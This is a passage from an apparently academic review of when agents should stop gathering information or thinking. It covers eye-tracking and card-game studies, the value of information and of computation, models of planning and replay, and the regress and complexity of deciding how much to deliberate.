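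Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people often make up their minds first and then look at what they are about to choose. Participants' eyes continued to turn towards the chosen snack even after they had pressed the key. This can't fully explain the link between looking and choosing, because the length of the first look predicts the choice better than it would if looking had no effect before the decision. Experiments that control where people look find a small effect on choice, typically 2 to 4 percentage points. For models of stopping, looking after deciding means that some looking time is not spent gathering evidence, and that people may have stopped deliberating well before they respond.

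### Looking at the favourite

The phone game shows a preference for the favourite more clearly, because the experimenters could calculate how informative each card was. Suppose a player has turned over a 9 in one row and a 2 in the other. The first row's product could range from 9 to 90, and the second's only from 2 to 20, so a second card in the first row is more informative. This is true whether the player has to find the larger product or the smaller one. Players looking for the larger product did tend to turn over a card in the row with the 9, but those looking for the smaller one tended to choose the row with the 2.

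The same preference affected when players stopped. They were more likely to guess immediately after a first card that favoured its own row than after an equally informative card that counted against it. Mistaken beliefs about the cards or the costs couldn't explain this, since they would affect both versions of the game alike. Monkeys that uncover information by moving their eyes also tend to look at the option they currently favour.

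*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022) reported something similar in a task with no prizes to look at. People judged which of two patches held more dots, then had four seconds to look at either patch again before judging a second time. They looked longer at the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, although comparing the patches required attention to both. The more they favoured it while looking again, the less likely they were to change their minds.

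In a second experiment with 18 people, the experimenters controlled how long each patch appeared on some trials, often showing one for three times as long as the other. On those trials, the extra time had no effect on whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that evidence has more influence when people have chosen to look at it. A simpler explanation is that people who were already inclined to keep their first answer looked more at the patch they had chosen, so the looking reflected their decision but didn't cause it. Accuracy was about the same whether or not people controlled their looking, so favoring the chosen patch did little measurable harm here.

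Looking at a favourite is not necessarily confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or overweight evidence that agrees with what one already believes, because the search may turn up bad news about the favourite. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the possible later probabilities average out to the present one wherever they look, as they did for the bird. A poor choice of where to look can therefore waste effort, but it can't push beliefs in a preferred direction unless the person also misjudges what they find.

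Sometimes the best option to check is the one that already seems likeliest. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), 46 people each played 100 games with four buttons. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and otherwise they lit up green. The player had between 2 and 15 presses to identify the 90% button. The best policy is always to press the available button that currently seems likeliest to be it. A red light multiplies the odds in that button's favour by 1.8, but a green light divides them by 5, so pressing it is a severe test.

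People found the right button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the best policy and 25% for guessing. Guiomar and colleagues divided this shortfall into losses from poorly chosen presses and from wrong conclusions. People lost less through poorly chosen presses than any of the language models in the study, including some that drew conclusions as well as people did or better. People also followed the best policy more closely when their favourite button was temporarily unavailable, so they weren't just pressing the same button out of habit. But the experimenters fixed the number of presses, so the result doesn't show whether people know when to stop.

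Hunt and colleagues offer a different defence of looking at the favourite. Animals in the wild seldom compare two options side by side. They more often meet one at a time and have to accept or reject it, so it helps to examine the most promising option first. What they learn may also help them carry out the choice. For example, a bird that has decided to fly to a hedge needs to look at the hedge to see where to land, not at the bush it is leaving.

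This is a plausible account of where the habit comes from, but it doesn't make the habit useful in the card game, where the only action left is to tap a row. The supporting evidence is also weak. Players who were more drawn to possible gains in a separate gambling game showed most of the biases more strongly, but the differences were small, and one was slightly reversed in one version of the game. A better test would vary how hard it is to act on the chosen option while keeping the choice equally easy. If looking at the favourite helps with the coming action, people should do it more when the action is harder.

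### News that cannot change a choice

Animals will give up rewards for information that could not change any of their choices, although the standard model gives such information no value. *The Signal for Good News and Value of Information in Human Choice* (Sawalha, 2018) describes pigeons choosing between two options with the same delay. One always brings food, while the other brings it only half the time but shows a colour at the start of the wait that signals whether food is coming. Pigeons will give up food for the second option, even though they cannot act on the signal. Macaques also give up some reward to learn an outcome sooner, and people are more willing to gamble if they will be able to watch the result unfold.

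Some information that seems useless may be useful. In nature, early news usually helps an animal decide what to do next, and an animal that knows what is coming can stop preparing for other outcomes. People may also buy useless information by mistake. Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine being offered a cheap holiday just after a hard exam. More than half would buy it if they knew they had passed, and more than half if they knew they had failed. If they didn't yet know the result, only about a third would buy, and 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. *Paying For Confidence* suggests that they wrongly expected the result to change their decision because it would change their reason for buying, from a reward if they had passed to a consolation if they had failed.

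Other cases seem to need a change to the model. People avoid news as well as seek it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline a test that would tell them whether they will develop it, though the answer could matter for decisions about children or money. The usual remedy is to let utility depend on what a person believes while waiting, as well as on what eventually happens. If v(b) measures how good it is to live with belief b, then

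worth of news = expected improvement in the choice + average of v(bₑ) − v(b) − cost

where bₑ is the belief after news e. If v is a straight line, the two new terms cancel out and the standard model returns. If it curves upwards, people will pay for useless news, and if it curves downwards, they will pay to avoid it. One person can do both. Someone for whom a little hope is worth a lot, and certainty of a good outcome is worth a lot more than near-certainty, will want to hear news that is probably good and avoid news that is probably bad.

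v alone doesn't explain why pigeons prefer the option that only sometimes brings food. With the option that always brings food, a pigeon has no doubt to resolve and can look forward to the food for the whole wait, so v should favour that option too. To explain the pigeons' preference, a model also has to count the change in belief, so that good news is worth more when it is a surprise and bad news doesn't cancel this out.

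People may also want to know about one thing in particular. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) varied the average and the spread of prizes independently to separate wanting to know the total reward from wanting to know about a single prize. Someone who wants to know the total should ask about the prize that varies most, while someone who enjoys hearing about good prizes should ask about the one with the highest average.

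These additions make it reasonable for some people to keep looking after their choice is settled, and for others to stop while useful evidence is still available. They also make the model much harder to refute, since some value of v can justify stopping at almost any point. Researchers can avoid this problem by first measuring v from how much a person will pay for news that can't affect any choice, then using it to predict when the same person will stop looking before a choice that matters.

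## Planning as a search for information inside the agent's own model

Hunt and colleagues proposed that planning is a search for information inside the agent. If so, the value of a thought should follow from the same reasoning as the value of an observation. Several models of planning work this way, but they differ in how much thinking they evaluate at once, and therefore in when the agent should stop thinking.

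### Trees too large to search

A decision tree starts from the agent's current situation. Each available action is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. A path through the tree is one possible sequence of actions, and its value is the total reward along the way. An agent that could examine every path would take the one with the highest value.

If every situation offers two actions, there are 2ⁿ paths of n steps. At ten paths a second, an agent could examine all the ten-step paths in under two minutes, but the twenty-step paths would take 29 hours. Uncertain outcomes add more paths, because each action can then lead to several situations. Some problems take less work than examining every path, because many paths lead to the same place and the agent can reuse what it has already worked out. A grid of 49 squares has only 49 places to evaluate, however many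 ways there are to cross it. But if the value of a place also depends on what the agent did on the way there, such as which berries it has already eaten, the agent can reuse much less.

The agent therefore has to leave most of the tree unexamined, and its choice of which part to examine matters a lot. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Garry Kasparov's chess match against the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov evaluated about three positions a second and Deep Blue evaluated 200 million, yet Deep Blue won by only 3.5 to 2.5.

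### The value of one computation

Suppose the bird can fly home by either of two routes, with food along both. It knows route A well, and A is worth 10. It has never flown the whole of route B, but it has flown each stretch separately, so it could work out B's exact value by going through the stretches in its head. Before doing so, it estimates that B is worth 9, and its uncertainty about the exact value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.

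The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen outcome from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step:

VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's present belief, U(b) is the expected utility of the option that now looks best, and b′ is the belief after computation c. For the bird, U(b) is 10. If the simulation shows that B is worth less than 10, the bird takes A, as it would have done anyway, and the thought has gained it nothing. If B is worth more than 10, the bird gains the difference. On average it gains

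E[max(B − 10, 0)] = 3 × [φ(1/3) − (1/3) × Φ(−1/3)] ≈ 0.76

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. In other words, there is a 37% chance that B turns out to be better, and when it is better, it is better by about 2.1 on average.

Suppose the simulation takes two seconds. If the bird could otherwise earn 0.3 a second, simulating means giving up 0.6, which is worthwhile. If it could earn 0.5 a second, simulating means giving up 1, and the bird should take A at once. The break-even rate is about 0.38 a second, so even with the same routes and knowledge, the bird should simulate only in an environment poorer than that.

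This calculation treats the result of a thought as a random draw, even though the bird's own knowledge already determines it. The ideal agent of standard decision theory knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would have no reason to think. The models in this section apply to agents that don't know everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent can be uncertain about the result of a calculation it hasn't done, and it can judge from similar cases how far the result is likely to be from its first guess. That guess has to be unbiased, so if the bird expects the simulation to raise its estimate of B, it should raise the estimate now.

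The calculation also assumes that the options stay the same while the bird thinks. Lin (2015) drops this assumption in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, where one example is a Mars rover that has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Lin models thinking as an action during which the world moves on, and defines the value of computation as the long-run advantage of thinking now over acting now on the current plan. If a rival is eating the food on route A, for instance, A might be worth only 9 after two seconds. The bird would then average 10.2 by simulating B first, compared with 10 by leaving at once, a gain of only 0.2 before subtracting the reward it could have earned elsewhere.

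### Planning or habit

The earliest of these models, by Daw and colleagues, covers only whether the agent should plan at all. In this model, the brain uses either an action's planned value or its stored value, whichever is less uncertain. Planned values are less uncertain at first because a single new experience immediately affects the planned value of every action that could lead to it, while stored values change gradually. Neither value ever becomes certain, because the task might change.

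Planning keeps its advantage over habit longest for actions close to the reward, because it needs fewer error-prone steps there. In the simulations, habit eventually took over the lever press, two steps from the food, but not entry to the food tray, one step away. Well-trained rats show the same difference, although in the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, it was statistically significant only in an analysis that pooled the control animals with two groups that had brain lesions.

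This model has no real stopping condition, because planning goes on all the time and the only question is whether the agent uses the result. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that habit would then save no time, and that the model can't explain why responses get faster with practice. In their own model, the agent plans the value of an action a only if

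VPI(a) > R × τ

VPI(a) is the value of perfect information about action a, R is the average reward per second, and τ is the time that planning takes. This is the bird's calculation for route B. The agent works out VPI from its stored values and their uncertainty, so it can decide whether to plan without planning first.

Practice makes the stored values more certain, which lowers the value of planning. How fast it falls depends on how close the options are:

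| Standard deviation of B | Gain from simulating B, if B is estimated at 9 | Gain from simulating B, if B is estimated at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

If simulating a route reduces the bird's reward by 0.6, the bird should stop simulating a route it values at 9 once the standard deviation of its estimate falls below about 2.6. If it values both routes at 10, it should continue until the standard deviation falls below 1.5. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, the habit system forgets old experience, so its estimates always remain uncertain. If two actions remain equally good, the agent may therefore keep planning even after extensive practice.

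This fits the finding that extensively trained rats still respond to a change in the value of their food if they can choose between two levers that deliver different but equally attractive foods. Daw and colleagues instead attribute this finding to the rats' experience being spread over more actions. Keramati and colleagues predict that the rats would form a habit if one food were much better than the other, but calculate that the older model predicts continued planning. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

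In one simulation, rats received either 40 or 240 training trials. Deliberation stopped after about 100 trials, so when the food later became unappealing, only the rats with 40 trials changed their behaviour at once. The others kept pressing the lever without getting anything, which lowered their average reward. They then lost less by taking time to think, so they began to plan again and adjusted their behaviour.

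The rule assumes that planning gives the right answer. At the start of a new task, the agent's stored values are very uncertain, so an agent following the rule plans, even though it may not yet know anything about the task that it could use to plan. The rule can also fail to trigger planning when it is needed. If someone tells a well-practised person that the rewards have changed, the person's stored values stay as certain as before, so under the rule the person acts without stopping to think.

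### How far to plan, and in which direction

In practice an agent can plan a few steps ahead and guess the rest, as a chess player does who looks three moves ahead and then counts the pieces. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, develop a stopping rule for this kind of planning. After two steps of thought, the value of a path is

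r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the agent has worked out, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) is the stored value of the place where its planning has ended. If only V(s) is uncertain, with variance σ², the variance of the total is γ⁴σ². With another step it becomes γ⁶σ², because the guess now applies to rewards that are further off and count for less.

Before each planning step, the agent estimates the gain from extending each path by one step. It extends the path with the largest gain if that gain is more than the average reward it could earn in the time this takes. Otherwise, it stops planning and acts on its current estimates.

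A single step usually gains much less than a complete answer. Sezener and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 in their simulations, and at that setting the agent should expect one more step to shift its estimate of a path by only about 31% of the present standard deviation. For route B, the first step is worth 0.07, compared with 0.76 for learning B's exact value. If each step takes a quarter of a second and the bird could otherwise gain 0.3 a second, a step uses time worth 0.075, so under the rule the bird should not start. Yet three steps together would be worth 0.24 and use time worth only 0.225. The rule considers only the next step, so it can stop too soon, for the same reason that the bird gave up on the hedge after one bad look. One step is unlikely to overturn A's lead, and the second step adds more than the first.

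Which path the agent thinks about next depends on both the path's estimated value and its uncertainty. A path that looks slightly worse than the best one may deserve more thought if its value is very uncertain than if it is almost certain. If a path begins with a large loss, further thought is unlikely to show that it is the best, so the agent drops it. People also tend to abandon a line of thought when they reach a large loss, which is known as pruning. Researchers had explained pruning as a reflex that sometimes leads people to miss the best plan. Sezener and colleagues show that it can also result from using time efficiently.

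The simulations of pruning, however, didn't use the model's stopping rule. They gave the agent a limited, randomly drawn number of steps, and the model decided only where to use them. The match with human behaviour therefore supports the rule for choosing a direction but not the rule for stopping. The main version of the model also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that planning reduces uncertainty only through discounting. In this version, an agent that doesn't discount gains nothing from further planning, even though positions in chess, for example, often become easier to judge as the game goes on.

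*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* considers an agent that can take a fixed number of samples from an infinitely large tree. The agent decides how to use all the samples in advance, then takes the best path it has found. Following a few branches a long way, rather than spreading the samples over many first steps, is close to optimal. But the agent can't stop early when the first few samples show which path to take, so the model can't be used to work out when to stop searching.

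### Gain and need

An agent can also plan when it has no choice to make at the moment. It might go over its memories while resting, for instance, and update its stored values so that it can act quickly later. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the value of going over a particular memory is the product of two quantities:

value of an update = gain × need

Gain is how much the update improves the agent's results on each visit to a place by changing what it does there. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

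Suppose the bird turns left at a junction because its stored values are 6 for left and 5 for right. If going over its memories raises the value of right to 8, it will turn right from then on, for a gain of 2. If the value of left rises to 9 instead, the gain is zero, because the bird would have turned left anyway. Lowering the value of left can be just as useful as raising the value of right. If left falls to 3, the bird switches to right, and the gain is again 2. With a need of 5, each of the useful updates would be worth 10. An update at a rarely visited junction, with a gain of 20 but a need of only 0.1, would be worth 2.

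Gain and need also affect the order in which the agent goes over its memories. After an unexpected reward, the most useful update is to the step just before it, then to the step before that, so the sequence runs backwards. Before a journey, need is highest for the places just ahead, so the sequence tends to run forwards. Researchers have recorded both orders in rats during replay, brief brain activity that runs through a series of places the rat is not currently visiting.

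In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) describe this theory's stopping condition as a threshold. The agent stops updating when no remaining update is worth more than the threshold, which represents the value of what else it could do with the time. A resting animal has little else to do, so its threshold should be low, and it can have thoughts that would be too slow during a chase. The theory describes which memories would be best to go over, but it doesn't explain how a brain could find them, because finding the most valuable update means working out what each memory would change, which is most of what planning involves.

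### Thinking as a series of decisions

All these rules are shortcuts for solving a more general problem. What the agent should think about next depends on the results of its earlier thoughts, so thinking is itself a series of decisions. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) traces this idea to work on the value of information in the 1960s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of how to choose computations and applied it to a program that played the board game Othello.

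The current version is the metalevel decision process, which has the same four parts as the Markov decision process but applies them to thoughts:

| Part | Markov decision process | Metalevel decision process |
|---|---|---|
| States | Situations in the world | The agent's beliefs |
| Actions | Acts in the world | Computations, plus the option to stop and act |
| Transitions | How likely each act is to lead to each situation | How likely each computation is to lead to each belief |
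| Rewards | What the agent receives after each act | Minus the cost of each computation, then the expected utility of the best option when the agent stops |

The value of a belief state b is

V(b) = max [ U(b), max over c of ( −cost(c) + Σ P(b′ given b and c) V(b′) ) ]

This is the same equation that determines when the bird should stop looking at the hedge, with computations in place of looks. The full value of a computation includes the value of computations that may follow it, so V(b′) replaces U(b′) in the earlier formula. The agent should stop planning when no computation has a positive value.

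In one of the test problems that Callaway and colleagues use, an agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, and receives 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each computation produces one piece of evidence for one outcome or the other. At first every probability is equally likely, so predicting at once is worth 0 on average. After one computation the agent is right two times in three, and its prediction is worth 1/3. A second computation cannot help by itself, because it can produce a tie but cannot reverse the prediction. A third computation can break that tie, so a plan to do a second, and then a third if necessary, raises the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.40. The plan takes 1.33 further computations on average, so it is worthwhile if each one reduces the reward by less than 0.05. A myopic agent, which considers only the next computation, stops after the first, however small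 that reduction is.

The myopic rule stops at the right time if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Otherwise, it may stop too soon. A more accurate shortcut, from the paper with Hay and Russell, is the "blinkered" rule, which looks several computations ahead but only at computations about one option at a time. With it, the bird could see that three steps along route B are worth taking together. But the rule takes much longer to compute and doesn't apply directly to planning a sequence of actions.

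Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. Before subtracting its cost, the benefit of the best course of thinking is at least the benefit of one computation followed by a choice, and at most the value of perfect information. They take a weighted average of such quantities, subtract an estimate of the cost, and set the weights by trial and error. In the prediction problem, this method came within about 5% of the best possible performance at every cost. Wherever the best policy used more than one computation, the method did 7% to 36% better than the myopic rule.

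In the same problem, the value of perfect information was a better guide to the true value than the myopic value when the penalty for each computation was very small, and a worse one when the penalty was large. This makes sense, because an agent will probably keep thinking until it is nearly certain if the penalty is small, and stop after the next thought if it is large. Two of the earlier models fit these extremes, provided the agent's model of the world is accurate. Keramati and colleagues assume that planning provides a complete answer, which is correct if planning comes only as a single block. Sezener and colleagues value each step as if it were the last, which is nearly correct if the agent can take only one step.

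An agent may also be able to learn from experience when thinking is worthwhile, which avoids much of the thought needed to calculate its value each time. Callaway and colleagues cite evidence that people do this. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, models the same ability with a neural network that controls its own planning as well as its actions. However, what an agent has learned may be wrong for an unfamiliar problem.

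### How far the parallel with looking goes

The same equations describe looking and thinking, so the reasons to stop looking are also reasons to stop thinking. Thinking has value only if it might change a choice, its returns eventually diminish, and it takes time that the agent could use for something else.

The main difference between thinking and looking is that thinking brings in no new data. Suppose that half of the variance in the bird's estimate of route B comes from something the bird has no memory of, such as whether a hawk has recently moved in. Simulating the route can resolve only the other half, which reduces the simulation's value from 0.76 to 0.44. This is less than the 0.6 the bird would give up by simulating at the lower reward rate, so it should not simulate the route. Repeating the simulation would not help because it would give the same answer each time, whereas repeated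 looks could eventually reveal whether there is a hawk.

The problem is worse if the bird does not realise that its model could be wrong, because it will then overestimate what the simulation is worth and trust the result too much. Antonov and Dayan demonstrate this with a simulated agent in a maze. A barrier blocked a short route to the goal, and during its first 2,000 moves the agent learned to take a longer one. They then removed the barrier and gave the agent another 2,000 moves. It kept to the longer route because its internal model still contained the barrier, and each round of planning confirmed that the longer route was best.

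Thinking has advantages too. The bird can imagine flying past the hawk without any risk of being caught. It can also think about a distant place without going there, but it has to travel to look behind the hedge. And because only the final choice earns anything, it has no reason to prefer simulations with pleasant outcomes. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, every trial counts towards the total, so trying a poor option sacrifices reward even if it is informative. Tolpin and Shimony point out that choosing among simulations is instead what statisticians call a selection problem. Some popular planning programs borrow their rules from bandit problems, and according to Sezener and colleagues, they avoid simulations that look unrewarding even when these would help them choose. Looking is like simulation in this respect if the looks themselves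 earn nothing, as with the bird on its branch.

### Models that cover both

In 2021, Hunt and colleagues found no unified model of planning and information search. Antonov and Dayan have since moved towards one by extending the theory of gain and need to agents that are uncertain about the world. They include the agent's beliefs in the states it thinks about, so it can work out in advance what it might learn by going somewhere and how it would use that knowledge.

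The simplest example has two options. One is known to pay off 51% of the time, and the other has an uncertain chance that averages 50%. An agent that plans with the averages will always choose the first. But an agent with two trials can do better if it starts out treating every possible chance for the second option as equally likely. If it tries the second option first and wins, its estimate for that option rises to 67%, and it can choose it again. If it loses, it can switch to the first option. This plan wins 1.09 times on average, compared with 1.02 for choosing the known option twice, so planning leads the agent to explore.

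In the maze, an agent of this kind considers that the barrier may be gone. It plans backwards from the barrier to its own position, raising the value of each step, until going to check looks better than taking the long route. If the barrier is still there, the agent has to undo these changes. When it updated one step at a time, it did not correct them all, because each correction seemed to have too little value by itself, and it remained drawn to places near the barrier. It recovered when it could evaluate a whole sequence of updates together. Myopic thinking can therefore misdirect an agent as well as make it stop too soon.

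Antonov and Dayan's model uses one scheme to decide both what to think about and where to explore, but it is less developed on when to stop thinking. They set the threshold for further thought by hand rather than deriving it from what the agent could be earning. The agent also looks only a limited number of steps ahead and assumes it will learn nothing after that.

The results come from simulations, except for a comparison with an earlier experiment in which rats saw food behind a see-through barrier in one arm of a maze. While the rats rested, their brain activity represented movement through that arm but not the other. The model reproduces this on the assumption that the rats thought they might be able to get past the barrier, but nobody measured whether they thought so. The comparison concerns what the rats were planning, and does not test whether the same model can predict how long an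 animal will look and how long it will think before it acts.

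## Whether thinking can be priced without more thinking

The bird simulated route B because the simulation was worth 0.76 and meant giving up only 0.6. Two arguments suggest that no agent could rationally make this comparison. One is that a fully rational bird would already know what route B is worth, so it would gain nothing from the simulation. The other is that the bird would first have to decide whether calculating the 0.76 was a good use of its time.

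### An agent that knows everything it could work out

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the first difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose a person wins $10 for naming the digit. Someone who hasn't calculated it will probably think all ten digits equally likely, so a guess is worth $1 and the calculation would add $9. It seems that they should calculate the digit if the time and effort are worth less than $9 to them. Standard theory can't give this advice, for the following reasons:

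1. An ideal agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability.
2. In the standard theory, those laws make the agent certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of.
3. Thinking brings in no new data and only reveals what follows from what the agent already believes.
4. Thinking therefore can't change an ideal agent's probabilities, so it can't change its choice.
5. Something that can't change a choice is worth nothing, so an ideal agent should never think if thinking has any cost.

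Philosophers call the property in the second premise logical omniscience. Real agents lack it. For example, someone can know the axioms of set theory without knowing all its theorems, as Lipman (1991) points out in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. On Hacking's account, an agent's probabilities have to respect only the logical facts it knows. The agent can therefore treat something as possible until it learns otherwise, and thinking works much like looking because it rules out possibilities. I. J. Good likewise allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. He also distinguished ordinary rationality from a second type, in which the agent maximizes expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes.

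Both responses give up some coherence. A common argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Suppose the digit is 7, and someone who gives 7 a probability of 0.1 sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The seller is mathematically certain to lose 90 cents. Hacking's version forbids only losses that the agent knows enough to foresee, so it allows this one. The probabilities of the ten digits must still add up to 1, since the agent knows that exactly one digit is right, but two equivalent claims can have different probabilities until the agent notices that they are equivalent. The agent can still be consistent over time if it trusts its future changes of belief, as in Skyrms's version of Good's theorem.

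One objection is that this approach is too lenient. In Lipman's model, someone can know a fact and a rule of inference and still doubt what follows from them. This is realistic, but if failing to notice a consequence is always an excuse, the theory requires almost nothing of someone who never thinks. Some philosophers therefore try to specify which conclusions an agent could reach with limited resources, and hold the agent responsible for those. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, works towards axioms for agents with such limits.

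Once an agent can be ignorant of what its beliefs imply, the value of a thought depends on that ignorance. In one of Lipman's examples, an agent chooses between $100 and an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime. Someone who thinks the number is random should take the second option, and checking is worth only about 9 cents to them. Someone who suspects a trick, and thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, should value the same check at $50.

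### The regress

The second argument applies to agents with limited reasoning:

1. A rational agent takes a step of thinking only if it has already worked out that the step is worth its cost.
2. Working this out is also a step of thinking, and it has a cost too.
3. Before taking any step, the agent therefore has to take another, and before that another, without end.
4. No agent can complete an endless series of steps before acting.
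5. Therefore, no agent can think rationally.

Economists sometimes write this regress as a series of problems P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on, where F adds the time and effort of solving the previous problem. For the bird, P is which route to take, F(P) is whether to simulate route B first, and F(F(P)) is whether to spend time deciding that. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Lin also includes the questions of whether the agent has considered enough alternatives and which decision rule it should apply. People do stop deliberating in daily life, and Lin asks what makes stopping rational.

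An agent that follows the first premise can do worse than one that never thinks. Suppose that at half of its junctions the bird has rarely flown route B, so simulating B is worth 0.76. At the other half it knows B fairly well, and simulating it is worth only 0.08. The bird always gives up 0.6 to simulate B. Working out whether to simulate takes another half second, which reduces its reward by 0.15.

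| Policy | Average gain per junction, compared with taking A at once |
|---|---|
| Never simulate | 0 |
| Always simulate | −0.18 |
| Work out each time whether to simulate | −0.07 |
| Simulate only routes it has rarely flown | 0.08 |

The last policy is best, assuming the bird can tell without effort how familiar a route is. It gives the same answers as the calculation without the bird having to do it.

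### Replies to the regress

One way to avoid an infinite regress is to count the cost of thinking about a problem but not the cost of deciding how much to think about it. In 1964, William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect" decision, in which the agent refines its calculation until the cost of refining it further equals the expected gain. Most economists who include a cost of thinking have assumed that the agent decides how much to think perfectly. But that decision is often harder than the original problem, so it is odd to assume that an agent that can't solve the original problem can solve this one.

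A better reason for stopping early is that the possible gains tend to shrink at higher levels. In the example, deciding perfectly whether to simulate would gain the bird at most 0.08 per junction over never simulating, so the decision isn't worth more than about a quarter of a second of thought. This limit helps a theorist decide how many levels to include in a model, but it helps the bird only if the bird already has some idea of how much is at stake.

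Lipman's reply is that the agent doesn't have to work through the levels, because they are only steps in the theorist's description of its options. The theorist starts with the possible actions and what the agent doesn't know about them. Each way of reducing that uncertainty is another option, such as using a calculator. The agent may not know whether the calculator can handle the problem, which creates more uncertainty and more options, such as buying a book of algorithms. If U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D gives the options it has for resolving that uncertainty, the theorist needs a set for which

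O = D(U(O))

Such a set already includes every way of thinking about the options in it. Lipman proves that one exists if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Reaching it generally requires going beyond every finite level, because a procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, and so belong to no finite level.

Given this set, the agent takes whichever option looks best to it, which might be to act at once. So we can assume without contradiction that an agent with limited reasoning chooses the way of thinking that seems best to it. But the proof doesn't show how to find the set. It also takes the agent's impressions of its options as given, however mistaken they are, so it justifies a way of modelling agents but doesn't give them a rule for when to stop.

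A third reply is that evolution or learning can supply the rule. The bird might have inherited a tendency to think before taking unfamiliar routes, or it might have learned from experience that doing so tends to help, as people seem to learn how much to plan. In either case, it doesn't have to calculate the value of thinking at each junction.

Callaway and colleagues show what such a rule might look like. In their prediction problem, where a correct answer earns 1, they looked for a simple formula for the value of another computation. When each computation cost 0.001, the formula that came closest to the exact values was

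0.76 × value of perfect information + 0.46 × myopic value − 4.5 × cost

When each computation had a cost of 0.1, the formula was just the myopic value minus the cost. The cost has a larger weight in the first formula because one computation usually leads to several more when the cost of each is low.

Learning a rule still takes work, but the agent does that work in advance. To learn their rule, Callaway and colleagues adjusted its weights 500 times and tested each version on 2,500 simulated decisions, or 1.25 million in all. If the bird missed out on 4 units of food while learning its rule, it would need 50 junctions to make up the loss. Evolution can spread the learning over many generations. But neither an inherited rule nor a learned one helps much with a new kind of problem.

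The last reply is to judge the whole agent instead of each step. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea in 1995 under the name bounded optimality. The best program is the one with the highest value of

V(program, machine, environment)

which is the expected utility of running the program on a given machine, or in a given brain, in a given environment. The table of policies for the bird makes a comparison of this kind. It is the theorist who compares the policies, so the bird doesn't have to justify each thought. However, the result depends on which situations count as part of the environment, and the best program overall may do badly in some of them. For example, a bird that simulates every unfamiliar route will do so even with a hawk close behind it.

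The last two replies reject the first premise of the regress. A thought can be rational because a good rule produced it, even if the agent never worked out what the thought was worth. This answers the claim that rational thinking is impossible, but it doesn't show that good rules are easy to find.

### How hard it is to allocate thought

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that several simple versions of the problem are hard. In one example, a newspaper company has until morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves 4. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that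 a proposed answer is quick to check, but the time every known method needs to find the best answer can grow far faster than the size of the problem.

The problem is easy if returns always diminish, because the company can then give each minute to whichever city gains most from it. The myopic rule works under the same condition. But algorithms often need setup time before they improve anything. The proof also doesn't rule out quick solutions when the numbers are small. With three cities and five hours divided into minutes, a computer could find the best plan almost instantly.

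Conitzer and Sandholm's second problem is to decide which options to evaluate, within a fixed budget, before choosing one. It is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when each option takes a single step to evaluate and the only possible payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. The third problem is to choose questions that will identify the state of the world. In general, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, a class that includes all the NP-complete problems.

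An example of the third problem shows why. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, since only that test could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen for it to land. The result can't identify the gap alone, but the robot can use it to choose the second test.

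Lin (of the Mars rover example, not the philosopher) reaches a conclusion that sounds much more optimistic, that planning with a cost of thinking is at most polynomially harder than planning without one. The proof involves running the planning program to the end, recording every stage, and pairing each stage with each situation the agent could be in. With 1,000 stages and 50 situations, finding out when to think becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with 50,000 states, one for each pair.

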